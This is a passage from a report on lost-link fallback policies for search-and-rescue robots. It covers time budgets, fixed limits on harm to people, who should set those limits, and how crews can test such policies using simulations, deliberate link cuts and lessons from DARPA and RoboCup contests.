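The way back may be safer than the way out, because the robot has already crossed that floor. If the return carried no risk, the best budget in the example would rise from 17 minutes to 67. A crew can't count on a safe return, though, because a door could close or a ceiling could fall after the robot passes.

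The model also assumes that the crew knows what each minute of searching will yield. PRoID estimates this with a neural network trained on floor plans, which predicts the rooms the robot has not seen. A collapsed building will not match its plan. Even in intact buildings, three robots using the simplest rule delivered only 49% of the map when nothing failed. Coverage rose to 68% when the robots returned only if doing so would deliver map at twice the rate of further exploring, because they had been turning back too readily on uncertain predictions. This counts against setting short budgets, but no robots failed in these runs, so returning early took time without saving any of the map from loss.

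A figure for gain per minute also fails to show who benefits. One of the six papers reviewed in *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes a hypothetical drone that searches for disaster victims from a base in a city centre full of students. It finds many people quickly, but most are young and likely to survive anyway, while older people further out wait. A short time budget could cause the same problem inside a building if the robot searches the rooms near the entrance and never reaches the far end. A crew that notices this can launch from another entrance or give one trip a longer budget.

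### Why harm to people needs a fixed limit

The formula leaves out harm to other people, and simply adding a term for it would make the formula a bad guide. Suppose a moving robot has a one in 1,000 chance each minute of injuring someone, and the crew counts an injury as a loss of 1,000 units. Each extra minute of searching also adds a minute to the drive back, so it adds two units of expected harm and three units of map. The formula would therefore favor continuing the search. After 20 minutes out and 20 back, the crew would have accepted a 4% chance of injuring somebody in return for a better floor plan.

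If the crew had weighted the injury at 1,600 units, the same calculation would have made the robot stop. The outcome depends on a number that somebody made up and that a person on the stairs can't see. That person also bears the risk without getting the map, and probably hasn't agreed to the exchange. The team can know and rely on a rule such as "the robot does not move while a team is on the stairs."

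Fixed limits are expensive, though. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, simulated a robot mapping hidden hazards that could destroy it, and changed only the way it scored each possible path. The averages below are for 40 trips:

| How the planner treated risk to the robot | Information gained (ignoring risk = 100) | Robots lost | Robots lost to hazards |
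|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 100 | 21.2 | 14.6 |
| Put a price on it | 93 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| Put a price on it and exaggerated small risks | 44 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Refused any path with over a 35% risk of a hazard destroying the robot | 20 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

Weighing risk against information nearly halved the losses to hazards and gave up only 7% of the information. The fixed limit prevented more losses but gave up 80% of the information, and the researchers found that tight limits could keep a robot from exploring at all. The third row uses a formula for people's tendency to overrate small dangers, which counts a 5% risk as about 9% and also changes how the planner values information. A nervous crew that overrates danger in the same way might lose more than half of its map.

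A crew should therefore weigh the risk to its robot against the value of continuing the mission, but set a fixed limit on the risk of harm to people. That limit will not bring the risk to zero, and according to the papers in Battistuzzi and colleagues' review, no rescue operation can. The limit works best as a condition that the crew can check, such as no unsupervised movement where people are working, or an immediate stop when the robot detects a person. Within that limit, D and g still account for the survivors the robot might find.

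### Murphy and Woods's alternative to Asimov

Isaac Asimov's science-fiction stories contain a better-known set of limits. His first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. A robot that has lost contact risks breaking this law either way, because it may hit someone if it drives on and may leave a survivor unfound if it stops.

In 2009, the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automated systems, proposed three laws to replace Asimov's laws of robotics. Murphy's post for the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), explains that the new laws matter in this field because a rescue robot has "humans behind the robot and humans in front of the robot".

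Murphy and Woods put the main duty on people, who may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles, and it must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

The last rule applies to robots that lose contact. Murphy and Woods complained that returning home after losing the signal was still not a standard function, although designers know that signals will fail. They compared a remotely steered robot to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. In their view, a robot that can only freeze needs more discretion. But the rule also counts against letting a robot wander where nobody can take over again.

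A later commentary, IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), objects that these laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions. The objection has some force against the two laws that address the robot, but little against a fallback policy, because the crew has already made the moral choice by setting the budget and the limits. The robot only has to keep time, follow a route and detect people.

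### The case for a cautious default

Unknown surroundings are the most obvious reason for caution. The crew can't estimate the risk per minute in a building that nobody has mapped, and the best time budget falls from 17 minutes to zero if the risk is 50% higher than they thought. But standing still has unknown risks too, and the crew sent the robot in because the building was unknown. Short trips address both concerns, since each safe return helps the crew estimate the risk of the next trip.

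Another reason is that responders or trapped people may be nearby. Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx (2024), in *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services*, held three discussion groups with 11 fire-service staff. Participants said that sharing a space with a ground robot can make people feel less safe, and that they need to know its plan to predict what it will do next. Battistuzzi and colleagues report a warning that someone injured and alone under a collapsed building could find a robot's sudden arrival shocking.

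This argument is strong when people are inside the building but weak when it is empty. A crew can switch the robot to a stricter policy before a team goes in, while the link still works. A simple return rule can also be easy to predict. Firefighters who know that the robot will come down the east stairs within 20 minutes can stay off them.

Responders also worry about accountability. *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue* (Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues, 2017) describes workshops with rescue workers. Battistuzzi and colleagues, who count 23 firefighters among the participants, summarise one concern raised there, that when a robot acts unsupervised and causes harm, it may be unclear whether the operator, the software developer, the maker or even the robot itself is responsible. This seems a better argument for writing the policy down than for always stopping,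 because whoever chose a rule that leaves a robot blocking a staircase is just as answerable for the result.

Distrust is harder to argue with, because a crew will not use a function it distrusts. The German nuclear team KHG steers all its robots by hand and is wary of untested technology. Chiou and colleagues found that it also wanted simple, sturdy machines with few or no extras. But its professional operators told the researchers that they wanted careful, gradual steps toward autonomy, with a person still involved.

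Other responders are more welcoming. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 responders from eight countries, and most had positive attitudes to robots. On average, they would trust a system's reading of a scene, such as what an object is, if it was right about 75% of the time. A robot moving unsupervised should have to be right much more often. The researchers also found their participants through professional contacts, so the group may be unusually keen on robots. Participants listed unstable communication among the obstacles to understanding a scene.

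Chiou and colleagues recommend variable autonomy, in which control shifts between the person and the robot as conditions change. This fits KHG's wish for gradual steps, but for a lost link the crew has to agree on the shift beforehand. The crew might start by allowing an automatic return of a few metres, and allow searching out of contact only after seeing many returns go well.

### The case for more discretion

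The main argument for giving the robot discretion is that survivors may die soon. If a crew halts its robot for half an hour while it restores the radio, someone the robot would have found in ten minutes could die. But the crew can't act on a find until it hears of it, so urgency justifies an early return as much as it justifies sending the robot beyond radio range.

A robot that stops can be useless or worse, and Atkeson and colleagues would not accept one that needs people to rescue it. The advantage of stopping is that a second robot can find it more easily. If there is no second robot and nobody may go in, the robot might as well try to return.

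The strongest argument for letting a robot continue without contact, when it applies, is that the crew will otherwise send people in. Losing a firefighter is far worse than losing a robot, so a policy that is cautious with the robot may be reckless overall. The argument applies less often than it seems to, because in a very dangerous building the alternative may be to wait. The commander should ask whether a team would actually go in and whether the robot could do that team's job.

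Battistuzzi and colleagues report the concern that people who overestimate rescue robots will use them under the wrong conditions or raise false hopes of saving someone, while people who underestimate them will not make full use of them. Responders also feared that a robot would be worse than a person at dealing with victims and could get in the way of medical staff assessing them. A robot may therefore take a person's place for the first look into a room, but seldom for the rescue itself.

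### Who sets the limit

The maker knows how the robot fails, so it should set the outer bounds, such as the robot's top speed when unsupervised and what it does when it detects a person. Makers already have legal duties for lost connections. But the maker does not know the building, so it shouldn't choose the search time. Its default search time still matters, because many crews will never change it.

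The operator knows the state of the battery, how well the tracks grip and where the signal faded on the way in. The operator is therefore the right person to estimate the robot's chance of getting back, propose a budget and enter it, but should not be solely accountable for that budget.

There is some evidence that the operator would get the blame. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. Although the crew on board would not have been steering, 21 chose the crew for ordinary driving, eight chose the system or its maker, and five chose the fire department. For emergency driving, 19 chose the crew. Those who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility.

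Researchers call this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. The survey was small and asked for opinions, not what the law says, and an ambulance crew sits inside its vehicle, unlike a robot's operator. But one respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. An operator who expects the same treatment will probably set every budget to zero.

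The incident commander should therefore set the limit. The commander knows who is missing, which teams are about to go in and whether anyone would go after the robot, and these facts determine D, L and the conditions that protect people. KHG already works this way, since the head of operation is responsible for the crew, the equipment and the plan, and can step in during robot tasks. Participants in Mioch and colleagues' groups feared that AI would leave commanders feeling they no longer controlled their own decisions. A commander who sets the budget in minutes, with conditions in plain words, keeps that control.

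Those participants also said that responders must be able to explain their decisions afterwards. A short written record makes that possible. It might look like this, with invented details:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Robot and area | Tracked robot 2, east stairwell, floors 2 and 3 |
| If contact fails | Hold for 1 minute, search for up to 10, then retrace the route |
| Early return | At once, if it finds a person |
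| Expected back by | 25 minutes after contact fails |
| Final stop | Motors off, for good, after 30 minutes |
| People | Nobody enters the stairwell before the robot is back or the 30 minutes are up |
| If it does not return | Nobody goes in to fetch it |
| Reason | Two people missing on floor 3, no radio beyond the landing |
| Decided by | Incident commander, 14:20, on the operator's estimate |

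The final stop lets a team enter later without wondering whether the robot is still moving. When time is short, the robot should wait on a landing rather than on the stairs.

The robot should also keep its own log. Murphy and Woods wanted every robot to carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators could see what it was doing when things went wrong. Firefighters may object, because participants in Mioch and colleagues' study feared that recorded data would be used against them, for instance by showing that they departed from protocol but not why. In many countries the law protects rescuers who act reasonably and in good faith, and a commander's note of the reason, written before the link failed, is good evidence that they did.

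## Testing a fallback policy before deployment

The commander's record specifies what the robot should do when it loses contact, but the crew needs to test the robot to find out whether it will. Timers, distance limits and return routes can each work alone but conflict when combined, as when Spot's emergency-stop timer interrupts the robot's return. A crew can look for these conflicts in four steps, each slower and more realistic than the last: listing the situations in which the link may fail, simulating them, cutting the link on the real robot, and rehearsing whole missions.

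### List the situations

A robot that copes with a lost link in a corridor may fail on a staircase, so the crew starts by listing the conditions that could change the outcome. For a tracked robot with an arm, the list might look like this:

| Condition | Cases to cover |
|---|---|
| Place | Level floor, staircase, doorway, far end of the route |
| Stage of the task | Driving, carrying unsent finds, hand on a valve |
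| Battery | Full, only just enough to get home |
| People nearby | None, a team on the return route |
| Kind of failure | Commands lost, pictures lost, both lost, contact coming and going |

These cases give 192 combinations. The crew can drop the absurd ones, such as turning a valve from a staircase, but will still have far too many to try on a real robot.

Past accidents can also serve as test cases. Quince's cable caught on the building during its return, a truck drove over the PackBots' cable, and ANYmal 1's path was blocked in both directions.

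### Simulate them

A simulator can run every combination and vary when the link fails. The crew or the robot's maker needs 1,200 runs to cut the link at each second of a 20-minute mission. If each run lasts 20 minutes, that is 400 hours of simulation, which ten computers could finish in under two days at real-time speed.

DARPA used a simulator to screen teams for the software-only track of the Subterranean Challenge. Under DARPA's *Qualification Guide* (2021), a team's software had to find at least one of about 20 objects in an hour of simulated time with no human input. The simulated robots could communicate only through a model of a radio network. Teams could make as many attempts as they needed and studied the log files afterwards.

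Simulation is good at exposing rules that conflict, such as a time budget that outlasts the battery. It is less reliable for grip, dust and water, and for details that nobody thought to model, like the protruding doorway that caught a four-legged robot in an earlier study. The crew should therefore use the real robot to repeat any case in which the simulated robot broke a limit or came close, and any case that involves stairs, slopes, cables or people.

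### Cut the link without warning the operator

The operator should know that the link will fail during the session but not when, because an operator who knows when the cut is coming will probably park the robot somewhere safe first. The tester can draw the times at random and include some runs with no cut.

*The Radio Degradation Challenge* (Patchou, Böcker and Wietfeld, 2024) describes a convenient test tool, a box that plugs in between the operator's computer and the Wi-Fi access point so that all traffic to and from the robot passes through it. The box can delay messages or limit the data rate. Unplugging it would stop every message but leave the robot's Wi-Fi signal at full strength, so a robot that monitors only signal strength would not detect the loss. Switching off the access point tests the more common case, in which the signal disappears too. The tester should also block traffic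 in each direction separately, and cover the camera while the link stays up, because an operator may mistake one fault for another.

Someone must still be able to stop the robot during these tests. A stop command sent over the operator link will fail when the link does, so the tester needs a separate radio. DARPA's Subterranean Challenge had a three-tier system that a crew could copy. Every robot needed a wireless emergency stop that its own team controlled, and any robot over 10 kilograms also needed a stop button on its body. For the third tier, DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) required robots over half a kilogram to carry a nine-gram receiver on a radio network that DARPA controlled. When DARPA sent the stop signal, the robot had 30 seconds to halt safely, and it stayed halted until someone reset the receiver. This let DARPA's staff walk in and collect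 robots after a run.

The receiver reacted only to a stop signal, so a robot out of the transmitter's range would have kept going. During a test, the person holding the transmitter therefore has to stay near the robot, as the people who followed the robots did in the Brisbane missions. Dummies should stand in for casualties and colleagues.

### Rehearse whole missions on a fixed routine

A full rehearsal shows whether the policy still works when people are tired and several things go wrong at once. A rescue crew could adapt the weekly "shakeout" that Team CERBERUS introduced after the first round of the Subterranean Challenge in 2019. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, members usually updated the software on some robots on a Friday and checked basic functions in the laboratory, such as mapping and planning. They then ran a mock mission of about 20 minutes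 somewhere easy to reach, such as a university basement or a garage.

At least once a month, the team took its robots to an underground site. About a week before, members agreed which new features to test, but the trip went ahead even if they weren't ready. The day before, each robot had to pass its own check. If one failed, the team fixed the software or went back to an earlier version, then put every robot on the same version and tested them all again. After that, nobody could change the hardware or the software. At the site, the team built a starting gate like DARPA's, laid out objects for the robots to find and ran several mock missions.

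The team tested at different sites so that its robots would not become tuned to any one of them. By its own list, it spent 86 days in the field at 15 sites in four countries from 2018 to 2021. *CERBERUS* also describes a rehearsal event that DARPA staged under contest rules. Even so, the final exposed the flaw in the lost-link software that left ANYmal 1 stuck.

A rescue crew could do the same on a smaller scale, cutting the link a few times in a stairwell each week and running a full mission in an unfamiliar building each month. Mines and caves probably interrupted the CERBERUS robots' radio naturally, but a crew that trains in an ordinary building will have to cut the link on purpose. The rule against late changes is worth copying exactly, because a software update can alter a timer or reset a setting to its default without anyone noticing.

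The rehearsal should also involve the people who don't drive the robot. The commander fills in the record, and a second team waits for the final stop time before entering. CERBERUS trained two supervisors in the year before the final. A crew likewise needs at least two trained operators, because the one who practised may be off duty.

### What to record

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Time to react | From the cut to the robot's first response |
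| Distance moved | Along the robot's path and in a straight line, up to its first stop and in total |
| Limits broken | Every breach of the time budget, geofence, force limit or distance from people |
| Data recovered | Share of the finds and map stored on the robot that reached the base |
| Robots returned | Those that regained contact or reached the start without help |
| Tasks finished | Compared with the same mission on a working link |

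Testers have to measure reaction time from the moment they cut the connection, because the robot's log records only when its software detected the loss. They can do this with a video that shows both the tester's switch and the robot. DARPA asked for the same kind of video when teams demonstrated their wireless stops in 2021.

The crew needs to set a pass mark for each measure before the test starts. For the robot that slows after two missed heartbeats and holds after five, the pass mark for distance would be 1.75 metres plus its braking distance. A policy should fail if it breaches any limit that protects people, however good its other results are.

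To find out why a run failed, the crew needs records from the robot. CERBERUS's robots stored their position, maps, planned paths, raw sensor data and computer load. They could not store everything for an hour because the memory was too small and recording used computing power. After every test, the team plotted the data to look for unexpected trends and wrote a short report of the main result and any fault that needed more work.

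While contact is down, the tester can ask the operator where the robot is and what it is doing. If the operator is often wrong, firefighters in the building won't be able to predict the robot either.

### How many trials are enough

Thirty is a common number. The camera-sharpness test in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022), for instance, uses 30 repetitions. Suppose the robot responds correctly in all 30 trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is:

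(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10% and n at 30, the chance is about 4%, so a failure rate much above 10% is unlikely. But a robot that fails one time in 20 would get through 30 trials without a fault about 21% of the time. These are the highest failure rates that a clean series leaves open, at 95% confidence:

| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
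| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 15%. To show that the rate is under 1%, the crew needs 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one.

Whether 299 trials are practical depends on how long each one takes. If it takes a minute to drive off, cut the link and watch the robot stop, 299 trials take about five hours. If a return journey takes ten minutes, they take about 50 hours. No crew will run 299 one-hour rehearsals of a full mission. A crew could require 299 clean trials of the first stop, which protects people, and 30 or 59 of the return. It could then run a handful of full missions to look for problems, without claiming to know how often they occur. Crews with the same robot, software and settings could also pool their results.

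The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble conditions in a real deployment. Three hundred stops in one dry corridor show very little about how the robot will stop on a wet staircase. A software update also weakens the earlier results, because they came from a different version.

The crew can also use rehearsals to estimate the risk of loss for the time budget. If a robot spends 300 minutes out of contact without getting lost, its risk of loss is unlikely to exceed 1% a minute, the value that gave a 17-minute budget in the earlier illustration. The crew would need 600 minutes without a loss to support a figure of 0.5%. By the same reasoning, CERBERUS's one stuck robot in 104 operating minutes is consistent with a risk as high as 4.6% a minute, which would leave no time to search in the illustration.

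### What the NIST and ASTM tests cover

Fire services that buy robots can consult standard tests that NIST helped to develop and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes. *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Radio Communications Line-of-Sight Range* (ASTM, 2021) applies to ground robots under remote control. It measures the greatest distance at which the operator can still steer in every direction, control the speed, stop precisely and see clearly through the camera. *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (ASTM, 2021) tests driving and inspection where the operator's antenna has no clear line to the robot. In *Standard Radio Communication Test Method for Mobile Ground Robots*, Remley and Koepke (2009) proposed an early version of such tests, which was used to compare the range of several radio systems at an exercise in Texas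 in November 2008.

ASTM (2021) lists the radio capabilities that responders need: working with and without a line of sight, getting a signal through buildings, rubble and tunnels, coping with interference, keeping the link secure and logging data. The list does not include how the robot behaves after it loses the link.

The range tests still help a crew decide where on a route to expect trouble. They would also be easy to extend. After finding the distance at which steering fails, the tester could have the operator drive the robot a little further, and measure how long it takes to respond and how far it goes.

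### RoboCup Rescue's degraded links

The RoboCup Rescue Robot League (2026) holds an annual contest for research teams. Robots drive over ramps, gravel and stairs, open doors, turn valves and map a maze while their operators sit out of sight. Teams earn extra points for controlling their robots through Patchou and colleagues' box, which degrades the link between operator and robot. At its harshest setting, the box limits the link to 5 megabits a second, drops 10% of messages and adds a 100-millisecond delay.

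Losing 10% of messages at random degrades a link but does not cut it. If a robot expects one heartbeat message a second and starts its fallback policy after five consecutive misses, this loss rate would trigger the policy about once in 31 hours, so a 20-minute trial would probably end without testing it.

The 2026 rules come closer to testing for a lost link, because they require autonomous robots to do all their computing on board and to be able to move and act even if the connection to the operator fails. But the league awards points for crossing lanes, completing tasks and making maps, so a robot earns nothing for stopping, even when that is the sensible choice. The maze is the closest test to a search without contact, because the robot must either transmit its map or carry it back to the start.

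Patchou and colleagues introduced the box to the main contest in 2024, with a delay of 100 milliseconds, plus or minus 20. They had also planned to limit the data rate but decided against it to make the first attempt easier. Teams that controlled their robots through the box earned double points for driving. Autonomous robots earned four times the basic points and did not have to use the box.

Four of the eight teams tried the box at the German event in April, and seven of 25 tried it at the world championship in July. One team completed so many fewer crossings over the poor link that doubling the points brought no benefit. Another did badly in Germany, then switched its video to software designed for streaming and compressed the pictures more. In July, it completed nearly 40% more crossings over the poor link than it had in April.

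The improvement came from one team at two events, and its operator may also have had more practice by July. Even so, it shows how such a test can help a crew, because the fault was in the video settings and the team could correct it in three months without building a new robot.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The most recent large test, the DARPA Triage Challenge, ended in November 2026. Robots and drones looked for people with simulated injuries, judged how badly hurt they were and sent reports to help medics decide whom to treat first. The final was held at Disaster City in College Station, Texas, according to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*.

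DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (1 August 2026) lists six kinds of difficulty: poor conditions for sensors, hidden casualties, rough terrain, moving obstacles, casualties whose condition changes, and limited endurance. Lost communication links are not among them, so the contest was not designed to test a fallback policy.

The rules advise that drones entering buildings should land where they are if they lose contact, because the usual response, returning to the launch point, makes a crash much more likely indoors. Drones that stay outside must instead hover or return when a team triggers an emergency stop, and may not land on the spot unless the operator tells them to. Splitting the policy by location makes sense, but a drone that goes in through a window needs to switch from one rule to the other while it still has contact.

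Landing in place was also safer at the contest than it would be in a real building. DARPA guaranteed a clear square metre just inside every doorway, whereas in a collapsed house a person may be lying there.

To reach the contest stage where robots worked alongside medics, a team's robots had to navigate by themselves for at least 60% of each run in the first three stages. Reaching 60% again in the medic stage earned a 15-point bonus on top of a score out of 100. Judges counted the robots as autonomous whenever nobody was inside a marked zone around the controls. Operators could still take over in an emergency, and every active robot had to report its position at least once a second. The 60% figure therefore measures how long operators left the robots alone while the link was working, not how the robots would behave if they lost it.

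The penalties are a better guide for crews writing their own tests. A robot that left its geofence was out for the rest of the run, though the team's other robots could continue. If any robot hit a casualty, the whole run ended. A robot that came too close to a casualty had to make an emergency stop and could restart only if an official judged it safe. The minimum distance was two metres for ground robots and ten for the heaviest drones. A crew could apply similar penalties to its own limits, such as ending a trial at once if a robot touches a dummy. DARPA's geofence relied on satellite positions, so a crew that tests indoors will need a fence drawn on the robot's own map.

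DARPA kept the three tiers of emergency stop and tightened some of the requirements:

| Stop | Who triggers it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Team's wireless stop | The team | Ground robots stop moving at once and reach a safe state within 30 seconds; drones hover or return |
| DARPA's wireless stop | DARPA's staff | Ground robots pause without losing power, so that legged ones stay upright |
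| Button on robots over 10 kilograms | Anyone beside the robot | Robot is motionless within 5 seconds |

The team's stop had to work only within radio range, so it did not protect against a lost link. The time allowances are also too loose to copy. Ground robots could drive at up to 5 metres a second, which is 150 metres in 30 seconds, so a crew should set its limit in metres instead of seconds.

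Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robots. The scenario was an open-air market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties spread across collapsed buildings, basements, cars and open ground. Robots that went into the basements may well have lost their signal for a time, but the score depended on finding, assessing and treating casualties quickly. The win is therefore good evidence that robots can help medics, but it is only weak evidence about any lost-link rule.

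### What these tests miss

Teams often know the test site before they start. At RoboCup Rescue, they may map the whole arena in advance except the maze. A robot finds its way back more easily through a building it has already mapped, so its success rate in the arena will overstate how well it would do in an unfamiliar one. A crew can avoid this by asking a neighbouring station to choose the building and block a door after the robot has gone through.

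Competition scoring tends to favour risk. At RoboCup Rescue, a crossing by remote control earns 1 point and an autonomous one earns 15. Ignoring lost time, a team gains by letting its robot drive itself even if the robot succeeds only once in 14 attempts, a rate no commander would accept in a stairwell. DARPA told teams in its triage rules to expect some robots to fail or get lost, and to plan for it. That is reasonable for research but misleading for a crew that owns one robot. In its own tests, a crew could subtract points for a missing robot and for anything the robot failed to report, using the values of L and D from the crew's time budget.

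Trials with actors and dummies are also easier than real rescues. An actor knows that a robot is coming and that it will keep its distance, while a trapped person may grab at it, crawl towards its light or panic when it moves. Nobody can test these reactions with real casualties, so a good record in trials is not a reason to relax the rules about moving near people.

Contests also make it too easy to recover a robot. A RoboCup team can carry a stuck robot back to the last end zone and continue after a pause of at least two minutes. At the Triage Challenge, two people could collect any robot still on the course once the run was over, and no one had to decide whether to send a firefighter in after it. A crew can make its rehearsals more realistic by leaving a stuck robot where it is until the end and making the next robot and the people on the stairs work around it.

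Real missions will test the policy under conditions that no exercise can copy. If the operator records the same six measures each time the link fails on a call, the crew can add the results to its tally. The crew can then shorten the time budget if failures are more common on real missions than in exercises.
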